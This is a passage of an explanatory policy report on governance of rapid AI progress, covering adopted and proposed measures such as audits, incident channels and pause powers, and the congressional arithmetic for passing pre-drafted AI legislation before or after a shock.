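| Reports on how far AI has automated AI research | Mostly voluntary and incomplete |
| Evaluators inside companies | Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI |
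| External audits | A voluntary White House accord with six US technology companies |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Announced in September |
| Advance powers to pause research workloads | Proposals |
| Limits on the pace of improvement | Proposals and voluntary pauses |

The measures that companies and governments had adopted mostly concerned information. In November, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* still described collective pacing as a possibility.

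In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the president's veto. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules. After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so some Republicans in each chamber would have to join them. Wiblin sees signs that enough Republicans might support mandatory incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protection and "kill switches", but not a slowdown strong enough to give companies the time he thinks they need.

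Wiblin expects Congress to want to act after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and advises people to draft careful legislation now so that it is ready. He also expects legislators who know little about AI to join the debate then, and simple slogans to dominate it. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, the columnist John Thornhill warns that a disaster could provoke a furious backlash and excessive regulation. A draft that experts had already debated could help to restrain an overreaction as well as save time.

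If a bill is already drafted, Congress might pass it within weeks of a shock, as the SEC acted within weeks of the flash crash. But drafting in advance works only if the shock comes well before the takeoff and leaves institutions able to respond. If the takeoff is itself the first unmistakable warning and lasts only days, it will be over before Congress votes.
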